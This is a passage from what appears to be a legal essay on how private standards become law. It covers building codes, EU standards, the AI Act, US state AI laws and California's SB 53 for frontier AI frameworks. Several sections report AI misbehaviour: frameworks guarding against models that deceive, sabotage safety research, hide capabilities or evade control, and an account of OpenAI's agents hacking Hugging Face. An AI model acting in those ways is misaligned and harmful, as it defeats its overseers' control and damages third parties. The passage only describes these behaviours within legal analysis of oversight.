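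UpCodes runs a searchable library of building codes and had posted ten ASTM standards in it. ASTM had since updated nine of them, but UpCodes showed the older versions because Philadelphia had adopted those. ASTM asked for a preliminary injunction, so the judges decided only that UpCodes would probably win. They also warned that the building code does not turn every standard it mentions into law. The wording of the reference determines how much of a standard the code adopts.

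The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that a copier should not win by claiming a lofty purpose. The Alliance had supported the standards organisations in the earlier case. Its argument has some merit, because builders use both ASTM's and UpCodes' copies to learn how to comply, and the judges admitted some overlap. But the dispute is about who may sell the text. If ASTM eventually wins, builders in Philadelphia will still have to comply with A252 and may have to pay to read it.

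Neither court held that a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. ASTM gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from selling standards, and the Third Circuit accepted that serious losses could threaten ASTM's ability to write new ones. For now, an American standards body can hold the copyright in a standard that people can be fined for violating, but it cannot change that standard's legal effect by publishing a new edition.

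### Cigarettes, crushed stone and toys in the EU

The European Union's tobacco directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide cigarettes may emit, and requires manufacturers to measure them using methods in ISO standards. A Dutch foundation, Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, objected that these methods don't sufficiently account for smokers blocking part of the filter. It wanted the Dutch authorities to use a tougher method called Canadian Intense. Courthouse News' *Cigarette showdown at EU court ends with a twist* mentions a study by the Dutch public health institute which found that more intense testing could put almost every filter cigarette on the Dutch market over the limits.

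The case reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, twice. *Filter cigarettes* (2022), a press release from the court, summarises the earlier ruling. The judges held that EU legislators may refer to a private body's standards as long as the reference is clear, precise and predictable in its effect. They also held that the tobacco industry's part in writing the standards did not by itself make the directive invalid. Because the EU had never published the ISO standards in its Official Journal, they did not bind the public generally, but they did bind manufacturers, who could obtain the official text from national standards bodies.

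This meant that one legal limit might have two methods of measurement. A court in Rotterdam concluded that nobody could enforce the ISO standards against the foundation, and that their method was inconsistent with the directive. The regulator and the tobacco companies appealed. In April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that the foundation could not insist on another method, because it did have access to the official text (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). The judges added that access to such standards must be general, effective, free of charge and non-discriminatory, and that the EU must pay for it.

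By Raz's test, the ISO method was the EU's own law throughout, because the legislators chose it to serve their own health policy, not out of respect for how ISO runs its affairs. The method was valid law, but whom it bound also depended on who could read it. Fuller raised the same difficulty in his story of King Rex, one of whose mistakes was to keep his code secret. The directive also names the ISO standards by number without giving an edition. This has not yet caused a problem, but if ISO rewrote one of them, someone would have to decide which version applied.

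Unlike the tobacco standards, most European product standards are voluntary. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the legal standing of one such standard in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on a bed of crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable, and the repairs cost the builder €1.5 million. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral rich in sulphur. Tests on samples from the building showed that the stone did not meet the Irish version of a European standard, EN 13242:2002, and the Irish High Court held that the supplier had broken its contract. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice what legal standing the European standard had.

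EN 13242 is a harmonised standard, meaning a European standards organisation wrote it at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. If a construction product met such a standard, governments had to presume that it was fit for use (the "presumption of conformity") and let it onto the market. A manufacturer could also prove that its product was fit in some other way.

The judges held that the standard "forms part of EU law" even though a private body wrote it and nobody had to follow it. Their main reasons were that people had to consult the standard to find out whether the presumption applied to a product, and that the Commission had requested the standard, monitored the drafting and published the reference that gave it legal effect. The standard had consequences for governments in particular. In an earlier case, Germany had broken EU law by imposing extra requirements on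 construction products that harmonised standards already covered.

The Court of Justice held, however, that the standard's method for measuring sulphur did not control how or when a buyer could prove a breach of contract. The directive was about access to the market and left the rules of evidence in contract cases to each country, so the Irish court was free to apply its own rules to the dispute.

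The standard for the stone therefore falls on both sides of Raz's distinction, and its text alone cannot show whether it is law. As the test for selling a product across Europe, EN 13242 was the EU's own rule, because the Commission had ordered it for a public purpose. But if a builder and a supplier write it into a contract, a court that holds them to it is giving effect to their agreement.

Lawyers still disagree about how much the ruling established. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, describes harmonised standards as non-binding technical specifications and expects the ruling to involve the European courts more in standardisation. The *Legal Opinion on the European System of Harmonised Standards* (2024) argues that the phrase "part of Union law" concerned only whether the Court of Justice had jurisdiction to answer the Irish court's questions.

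That reading is hard to reconcile with Public.Resource.Org v Commission, which did not concern that kind of jurisdiction. Public.Resource.Org, an American group, and Right to Know, an Irish one, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the publishers' commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It relied on its earlier finding that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and held that people have an overriding interest in access to the law. IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’* reports that national standards bodies then set up platforms to make access easier.

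The European standards organisations have reacted to this outcome more calmly than ASTM did to its defeats. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the second tobacco ruling and stressed that the judges had again not addressed whether standards are protected by copyright. The two organisations can accept letting people read standards for free if the EU pays for it and they keep the right to sell copies.

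### Harmonised standards under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act works the same way as the rules on crushed stone. Under Article 40, high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are presumed to conform to the Act's requirements if they follow harmonised standards whose references the Commission has published in the Official Journal. The same applies to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers.

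Suppose a European standards organisation adopted the sample clause as part of such a standard, and the Commission published the reference. A developer that installed control C before releasing a model at level H would be presumed to meet whichever legal duty the clause addressed. Using a different control would not in itself break the law, but the developer would have to show that it met the duty. The clause would be part of EU law for the reasons given in the Irish case, and anyone should be able to read it for free.

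The Commission's role also matters when the text changes. The presumption depends on a published reference, which can name a particular edition, as with EN 13242:2002. If a standards body softened control C, the presumption would not cover the new text until the Commission published a new reference. This works like a fixed reference that officials can update without going back to the legislature.

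ISO/IEC 42001 would carry a presumption of conformity under the AI Act only if a European standards organisation adopted it, or a version of it, at the Commission's request and the Commission published the reference. A company's certificate for the standard may be useful evidence of good management, but it does not by itself give the company that presumption.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

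Duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, before harmonised standards for them were ready. Article 53 requires these providers to document their models and to have a policy for complying with copyright law, among other things. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, including testing them for systemic risks, reducing those risks and reporting serious incidents. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill the gap. Independent experts drafted one in a process that the Commission's AI Office organised, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

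By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code, along with some smaller companies. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Articles 53 and 55 allow providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards give them a presumption of conformity. The main benefit of signing is a simpler relationship with the regulator. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, while other providers must explain how they comply by other means and may receive more requests for information. Meta has the same legal duties as OpenAI but has chosen a different way to show that it meets them.

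A signatory that departs from the code has therefore not automatically broken the Act, since it may have met the underlying duty in another way. But its signature can still count against it, because the Commission must consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine, which can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that signs gives up some of its freedom to argue later that the code's measures were unnecessary.

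As enacted in 2024, Article 56 also let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a kind of executive regulation, and give it "general validity" within the Union. This probably would not have made the code binding on Meta, though the phrase suggests it. The EU's data protection law uses the same words for codes that organisations across the Union may choose to join, and Articles 53 and 55 let providers outside the code comply by other means.

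In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop its power to give a code general validity, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the AI Act in 2026. Under the proposal, the Commission would only assess whether a code was adequate and publish its assessment. Whether it still has the power depends on the amended wording of Article 56(6). If that wording follows the proposal, the Commission can give a code no more than a favourable assessment, which the present code received in August 2025. Even if the Commission kept the power, the duty of a developer that has not signed the code would still come from Articles 53 and 55.

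### State laws that reward a framework

American states have tied AI law to outside standards in looser ways. They most often mention the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a federal agency, so its framework is not privately set, but it is voluntary and states treat it much like a private standard. They often name ISO/IEC 42001 alongside it or accept any other recognised framework.

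Colorado went furthest, with a law it passed in 2024 but never applied. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* explains that companies using AI for important decisions about people would have had to run a risk management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something comparable. Developers and users of AI could also have cited compliance with such a framework as a defence against the state's attorney general. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that a company could have used such a programme to show it had taken reasonable care.

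Colorado has since repealed all of this. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) confirms that the old law, which was due to start on 30 June, will never take effect, and that the new one doesn't require a risk management programme. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the defences were removed too. Companies lost little by this, because the repeal also removed the duty of care that made the defences necessary. The repeal alone was enough to remove the NIST and ISO documents from Colorado's law.

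Texas still has a defence. A company can use it if it discovered its own violation through an internal review and also substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the main framework, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework. A company that learns of a violation from press reports therefore cannot escape liability under this provision just because it holds an ISO certificate. The defence is narrower than Fryc suggests in describing it as protecting developers and users of AI who comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one.

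The words "most recent version" mean that the reference includes later editions. If NIST revises its profile, a company that relied on the old text may have a weaker defence, even though the Texas legislature has not changed the law. This is less troubling than it would be if companies had a duty to follow the profile. Nobody in Texas breaks the law by ignoring NIST, so a revision creates no new offence and only changes what a company must show to be protected. "Recognised" is vaguer, and a court may have to decide which frameworks qualify. Fryc mentions a New York bill that would let the state's attorney general name the qualifying standards, which would settle the question in advance but give that official considerable power.

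Other states have used outside standards differently. Montana requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that considers outside standards, but an operator could consider a standard and reject it. California and New York require large developers to disclose how they deal with such standards, as part of their laws on companies' own frameworks. Washington legislators have proposed a presumption of conformity for companies that follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, which is much closer to the European model.

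### From duty to defence

These laws differ most in how they affect a company that decides not to follow the standard. The table is ordered from the strongest legal tie to the weakest.

| Legal effect | Example | Position of a company that does not follow the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | NFPA 10 for shipyards; ISO tests for cigarettes | It breaks the law. |
| Presumption of conformity | Harmonised standards under the AI Act | It must show in another way that it meets the legal requirement. |
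| Accepted way of showing compliance | The EU code of practice | It must use other adequate means, but companies that follow the code have no formal presumption either. |
| Defence | NIST's profile in Texas | It breaks no law by this, but lacks one possible answer if the state sues it. |

A presumption helps a company more than a defence does because it applies before anything has gone wrong. A developer that follows a harmonised standard can put its product on the market, and a regulator who doubts that it is safe enough has to find evidence. A defence helps only after the state has accused the company, and the company has to prove that it qualifies.

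A defence also matters only where a developer could face a claim. The Texas law mainly forbids developing or using AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide or unlawful discrimination. It does not forbid releasing a model at level H without control C, so leaving out the control would not expose a developer to a claim under that law. The defence would therefore give developers little reason to install control C, even if the sample clause appeared in a framework that Texas recognises.

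This ranking is by legal effect, and companies may prioritize the rules differently. A Philadelphia builder who ignores A252, the steel pile standard, breaks a legal duty and risks a fine of $300 a day. A developer that declines to sign the EU code breaks no legal duty, but it must then persuade the Commission that it complies by other means, under a law with fines in the millions. The developer's lawyers may well pay more attention to the code than the builder's lawyers pay to A252.

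## Statutes that hold a company to the framework it wrote

Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, the state can penalise the largest AI developers for departing from safety frameworks that they write themselves. No official has to approve a framework beforehand. This is more unusual than adopting a private building code, which a city can read first. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law is the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed it in September 2025, described it as a blueprint for other states.

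### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It requires a framework only from "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

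A large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards, though it could probably satisfy this by explaining why it makes little use of them.

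The framework has to address only catastrophic risk. The legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

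The legislature set no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and prescribed no safeguards, so a developer can leave the sample clause out of its framework. But if the framework includes the clause, the developer violates the law by releasing a model at capability level H without control C.

Companies must review their frameworks every year. After a material change, a company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework, although the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework.

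In California, the penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can reach $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Late changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and added the exemption for good-faith statements, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Even for the smallest company that needs a framework, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, whereas fines for providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act can reach 3 per cent. A court might find several violations in one release, but the law doesn't specify how to count them.

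An attorney general cannot see whether control C was working on the day of a release, so the law also protects employees who can. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents may report violations, including departures from the framework, to the attorney general, and their employer may not retaliate. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell them every month what has happened to their reports. Late changes to the bill removed this protection for contractors.

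### Other states and Congress

New York and Illinois have passed laws of the same kind, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes both as having stronger requirements than California's. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). But a shorter deadline for reporting incidents or a larger fine would make a law stronger without limiting what a developer may write in its framework. A developer that left out the sample clause would be bound by it only if the legislators had prescribed something like control C themselves.

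Utah considered a similar bill that would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. The bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

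Congress could override all such laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but no attempt so far has produced a federal statute. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's reply that the commission has no authority to do this.

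The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, is the bill that matters most for company frameworks. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its co-author Lori Trahan outlined a version that would leave more protective state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Congress is unlikely to act quickly. At an event on 1 December, Fiefia and a privacy advocate both doubted that it would pass a comprehensive law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

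Trahan's version would make it hard to say whether SB 53 is more protective than the federal law, because SB 53's protection depends partly on what companies publish. It might be more protective if every company adopted the sample clause, then become less protective the following year if they all deleted it, even though neither statute had changed.

### Whether the clause itself has become law

A harbour authority might require every ferry company to publish a timetable and keep to it. If a company publishes a 9.15 sailing and its ferry leaves at 9.10, the company has broken the authority's rules, even though it chose that time itself and can choose another next season.

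There are good reasons to view the sample clause the same way. Under SB 53, it applies only to the company that published it, and that company can repeal it without legislators' approval. The legislators wrote that they intended "to create more transparency" and that major developers had already made publishing frameworks a voluntary practice. On this view, the only legal requirement is that a company follow whatever it has published.

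Another part of SB 53 supports this view. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule or guidance document on incident reporting that developers can follow instead of the state's reporting rules. The office may do this only if the document is at least roughly as strict as California's rules, and must revoke the designation if that changes. So when legislators wanted an outside text's content to count, they had officials judge it on its merits, but they provided for no similar review of frameworks.

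Raz's test, however, depends on why judges apply a rule, and it supports treating the clause as law. Developers have much less choice under SB 53 than parties to a contract do. A large developer must have a framework, and no customer or business partner can forgive a breach on the state's behalf. The attorney general sues to protect the public, and a rule that judges apply for that reason belongs to the legal system even if a company supplied the wording.

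One could also trace the clause's authority as Hart traced that of the Oxfordshire by-law. The company must follow the clause because it is part of the framework, and must follow the framework because *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires it. That section is law because the California Legislature enacted it. Unlike a council, which makes by-laws for other people, the company makes the clause only for itself. Given his view of contracts, Kelsen would not have thought this difference mattered.

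The ferry example makes the clause look more private than it is, because a timetable is mostly a matter of convenience, whereas the clause protects people who never deal with the company. It is reasonable to call the clause law for the company that published it, while it remains in the framework. But the legislature created only the duty to comply with the framework, so the company can still change the framework's terms.

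### Rewriting the clause the day before a release

Hobbes argued that someone bound only to himself is not bound. SB 53 partly answers this argument, because the company now owes compliance to the state. But the company still decides what it owes, and timing matters a great deal. Suppose a model has reached capability level H, control C is three months from completion, and the company wants to release the model on 10 June.

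| What the company does | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| It keeps the clause and releases the model on 10 June. | It has violated its framework and risks a penalty. |
| It deletes the clause on 9 June and releases the model on 10 June. | It has followed its framework as amended. It must publish and justify the change by 9 July. |
| It releases the model on 10 June and deletes the clause on 11 June. | It has violated its framework, and the later change does not undo that. |

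The public faces the same danger in all three cases. The law does not require the company to give notice of a change, persuade anyone that its justification is good, or keep a model under the version of its framework that applied when training began.

The company must still follow its own procedure for amending the framework, so if the framework requires a board vote, an email from the chief executive is not enough. Its justification must also be honest. If it claims that new evidence showed control C to be useless, when the real reason was the launch date, the attorney general could treat the claim as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

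During the 30 days, it is unclear which version of the framework is in force. On 10 June, the company's website may still show the sample clause. The company can argue that the legislature expected changes to come before publication, since it allowed a month in between. The attorney general can answer that a large developer must comply with the framework it has published, and that the new version had not yet been published. I expect the report due at release to limit the problem in practice, because the company must summarise in it how it fulfilled its framework. It would then either disclose the new version or risk misleading readers into assuming that the old one still applies.

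### A strict company and a vague one

A company can avoid even this much trouble by publishing less in the first place. Suppose a developer called Alder publishes the sample clause, and its rival Birch publishes this:

> For models that reach capability level H, we will apply the safeguards we judge appropriate.

Alder and Birch each have a model at level H and a half-finished version of control C. If both release on the same day, Alder violates its framework and Birch probably does not, although their models are equally dangerous. If Alder waits three months to finish the control, it loses customers to Birch. Either way, Alder's lawyers have a reason to recommend Birch's wording next time.

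The law does set a minimum. A framework must consist of "documented technical and organizational protocols", so a single sentence about good judgement would not be enough. A company that fails to publish a compliant framework faces the same penalty as one that breaks its promises. But Birch could add a schedule of tests, a committee and a sign-off form, and satisfy the definition without promising to hold back any model.

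A company might also publish a strict document alongside a loose one and claim that only the loose one counts. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Preparedness Framework are already separate documents. The California definition depends on a document's contents, not its title, so a judge might hold a company to both. Otherwise, a company could keep the law from covering its strictest promises by putting them in a separate document.

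### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the framework's High level for cybersecurity.

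For models at that level, the framework called for safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when a model's cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

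OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. He thought OpenAI should have either followed its plan or updated it before the release.

The two sides also disagreed about the model's capacity for long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this capacity. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule it out, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. This is a fair reason for doubt, but the framework's wording determines whether doubt is enough to require the safeguards.

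The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding on the dispute is publicly known. The attorney general did sue OpenAI in November, but over the attack on the start-up Hugging Face and under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

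### Who has the last word on a self-written rule

If the attorney general had sued over GPT-5.3-Codex, a judge would have had to decide what OpenAI's framework meant. The legislature's purpose favours the meaning a careful outsider would find in the text, because it required companies to publish their frameworks so that other people could learn how the companies manage risk. OpenAI's staff presumably know best what they intended, but readers cannot consult an intention that stayed inside the company.

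If a careful outsider could read a clause of the framework either way, two traditional rules of interpretation conflict. Judges often resolve an ambiguity in a contract against whoever drafted it, but when a law carries penalties, they tend to resolve an ambiguity in favour of the accused. Under SB 53, the company that drafted the framework is also the accused. A judge who regarded the framework as a private document would have a reason to side with the attorney general, while one who regarded it as part of a penal law would have a reason to side with OpenAI. The outcome of a case could therefore depend on whether the clause has itself become law.

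The good-faith exemption covers what a company says about its compliance, but not the duty to comply. If a judge found that OpenAI's framework required the safeguards, OpenAI would have violated it even if its staff sincerely believed otherwise, though their sincerity might reduce the penalty.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's clarification changed the framework or only explained what it had meant all along. If the clarification removed a requirement that readers had reasonably found in the text, it looks much more like a material modification made at the moment of release. A company that could make such changes whenever a model was ready would have little need for the power to amend its framework.

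Companies can try to settle these questions in advance by reserving the decision for themselves. The sample clause applies when a model "reaches capability level H", which a court could examine with the help of experts. If the clause instead applied when "our safety committee determines that a model has reached" that level, a court might look only at whether the committee had made that determination. The misleading-statement rule would still give the attorney general some basis for a claim if the committee had plainly ignored its own test results.

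Most disagreements will never reach a judge. The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53, and neither can a rival that kept its own promise and lost business. Unless the attorney general acts, the company's reading stands. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that the attorney general's office is building its own AI expertise, which it would need to challenge a laboratory's account of what a model can do.

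### Whether the law rewards vagueness

Critics of laws like SB 53 say they punish companies that make careful promises but not those that make careless ones. Alder and Birch show that these laws do create an incentive to make careless promises. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives the criticism some support, because OpenAI's main defence depended on wording that it admitted was ambiguous. If the framework had plainly required the safeguards for every High model, OpenAI would have had to install them, amend the framework or break the law.

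It is harder to show that the incentive has changed what companies write. Critics were already complaining about vague commitments in OpenAI's framework in 2025, before Newsom signed the law. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause about eight weeks after the law took effect, but it blamed competition and the absence of effective regulation. A company that earns billions is also unlikely to redraft its whole framework to avoid the maximum fine of $1 million, though it might to avoid a public finding that it broke the law. The original maximum of $10 million would have deterred more breaches, but it would also have given lawyers more reason to remove clear promises.

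Defenders of self-written frameworks argue that legislators cannot specify good safeguards for models not yet built. The legislature made a version of this argument when it called the frontier "rapidly evolving". Publishing even a weak framework also has some value, because anyone can compare Alder's clause with Birch's, and a customer or job applicant may prefer Alder as a result. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that a breach would be "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose and change its own plan, and requires only that it not violate the plan or lie about it.

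The law's record on incidents supports the defenders less than it first seems to. Legislators wrote a detailed definition of the incidents that developers must report, and within a year a serious one fell outside it. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no disclosure rule in SB 53 applied, according to a Politico report cited by The Next Web. A developer's loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The California Assembly committee's list of late changes includes narrowing some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, so legislators had not simply failed to foresee such an attack. The gap is better evidence of how the bill's supporters compromised than of how fast the technology moved.

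After the attack, OpenAI itself asked California for more prescriptive rules. In August it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past other people's security and reach confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The legislative session was nearly over, and Politico thought it unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Unlike the sample clause, this kind of duty would apply to both Alder and Birch, and neither could delete it.

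Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that prescriptive rules would burden smaller developers and protect firms like OpenAI from competition, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI had made much the same point about small companies a year earlier, when it lobbied for fewer state requirements. Legislators could avoid most of this burden by applying the new duties only to developers above the $500 million threshold, although a rapidly growing company would still have to prepare for them.

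The speed of the field is a good reason to let companies amend their frameworks quickly, but it doesn't justify every freedom they have under SB 53. Legislators could require notice before a company weakens a safeguard, instead of relying on companies to promise it. If weaker terms took effect only 30 days after publication, Alder could still delete the sample clause on 9 June but could not rely on the deletion until 9 July.

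A waiting period would not help with Birch, which has no strict clause to delete. Some legislators favour mandatory outside audits, but Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the panel that Keith covered that legislators would first have to define what an audit measures. He suggested drawing on established standards bodies such as ISO. An auditor at Alder could check whether control C was working on the day of the release, but without an outside standard, an auditor at Birch could check little more than whether the committee had met and signed its form.

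## Courts that use private standards no statute names

SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois cover only the largest developers, and most private safety standards appear in no statute. Courts still use these standards under older laws that make people pay for harm they carelessly cause and forbid companies to mislead the public. For example, the patient who was harmed when criminals used a laboratory's model to shut down a hospital's computers could sue the laboratory for negligence without claiming that the sample clause is law.

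The laboratory would probably deny that it owed a stranger any duty and would blame the criminals for her injury. The sample clause matters mainly to a separate question, whether releasing the model without control C was careless.

### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and Hooper were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale hit them off New Jersey. Each tug lost a barge. A radio forecast the evening before had predicted strong winds, and the masters could have sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, as four other tows did. But the only radios on board were the crew's own sets, which did not work.

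In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the tugs were unfit for the voyage because they lacked working radios. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with sets. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A reliable set cost little and protected the barges well. He concluded, "Courts must in the end say what is required" (quoted in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*).

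The ruling is narrower than that sentence, because Hand did not have to reject a practice that the whole trade had agreed on. He added that tug owners had no custom about radios, since some had them and some did not. He had only to decide which owners were right, and he found those without radios "too slack".

His reasoning matters for Alder, the developer that published the sample clause, and Birch, the rival that promised only "the safeguards we judge appropriate". Suppose Alder waits three months to install control C while Birch releases its model without it. Birch's vague wording may protect it under SB 53, but it is no defence to negligence, because the duty to take reasonable care does not come from Birch's framework. The injured patient could show the jury Alder's clause as evidence that developers knew about control C and could install it. She could do the same against a company that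 had published nothing.

### The Hand formula

Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) explained how to decide which precautions are due. The barge Anna C had broken loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sunk with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat if he had been on board to discover the leak.

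Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so it could not recover its full loss from the sinking.

Suppose control C costs $2 million and removes a 1 per cent chance of a $500 million loss. P × L is then 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million. This is more than the control costs, so a reasonable developer would install it. The control would not be worth its cost if it removed less than a 0.4 per cent chance of the loss.

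The relevant probability is the part of the risk that the control removes. If control C cut the chance from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent, it would prevent $1.5 million of expected loss and the formula would not require it. Nor would the formula require control C if the developer had already installed a cheaper control that removed nine-tenths of the danger, because control C would then save only another $500,000. A developer in that position could ignore the sample clause without being negligent.

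Such figures are rarely available in real cases. Nobody has years of accident records for models at capability level H. If one expert thinks control C removes a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster and another thinks it removes 2 per cent, the control is worth either $500,000 or $10 million, and the two estimates lead to opposite verdicts. The cost is also open to argument. A developer would want to count the sales it loses while it finishes the control, but much of that money goes to a competitor and is not a loss to society as a whole.

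A private standard that no statute names is still useful as evidence of what informed people thought before the accident. If several developers installed the same safety control at their own expense, they presumably believed the danger was real and that they could afford the control. A jury may find their conduct more persuasive than an estimate an expert witness produces for the trial.

Hand still gave custom some weight. He left open whether someone had to stay on a barge at night, and said that harbour custom might settle the question.

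### How much a standard weighs

In *Swords and Shields*, Marchant (2025) reviewed American cases on private standards to see how they might apply to accidents involving self-driving cars. In most states, following a standard helps the defendant (a "partial shield") and departing from one helps the plaintiff (a "partial sword"), but neither settles the case. For instance, a federal court in New Jersey let a claim over a staircase go forward because the stairs did not meet a voluntary ASTM standard, but noted that a jury could still find the standard unpersuasive.

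Courts usually give more weight to a standard from a recognised body such as ISO than to one that a group of companies drew up for the occasion. Acceptance across the industry adds weight too. The sample clause would therefore carry more weight as evidence once a standards body adopted it at stage 3, although judges would still not have to follow it.

A court may also exclude a standard that does not address the danger that caused the harm. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, concerns how a company manages its AI work, so it would do little to excuse a missing control.

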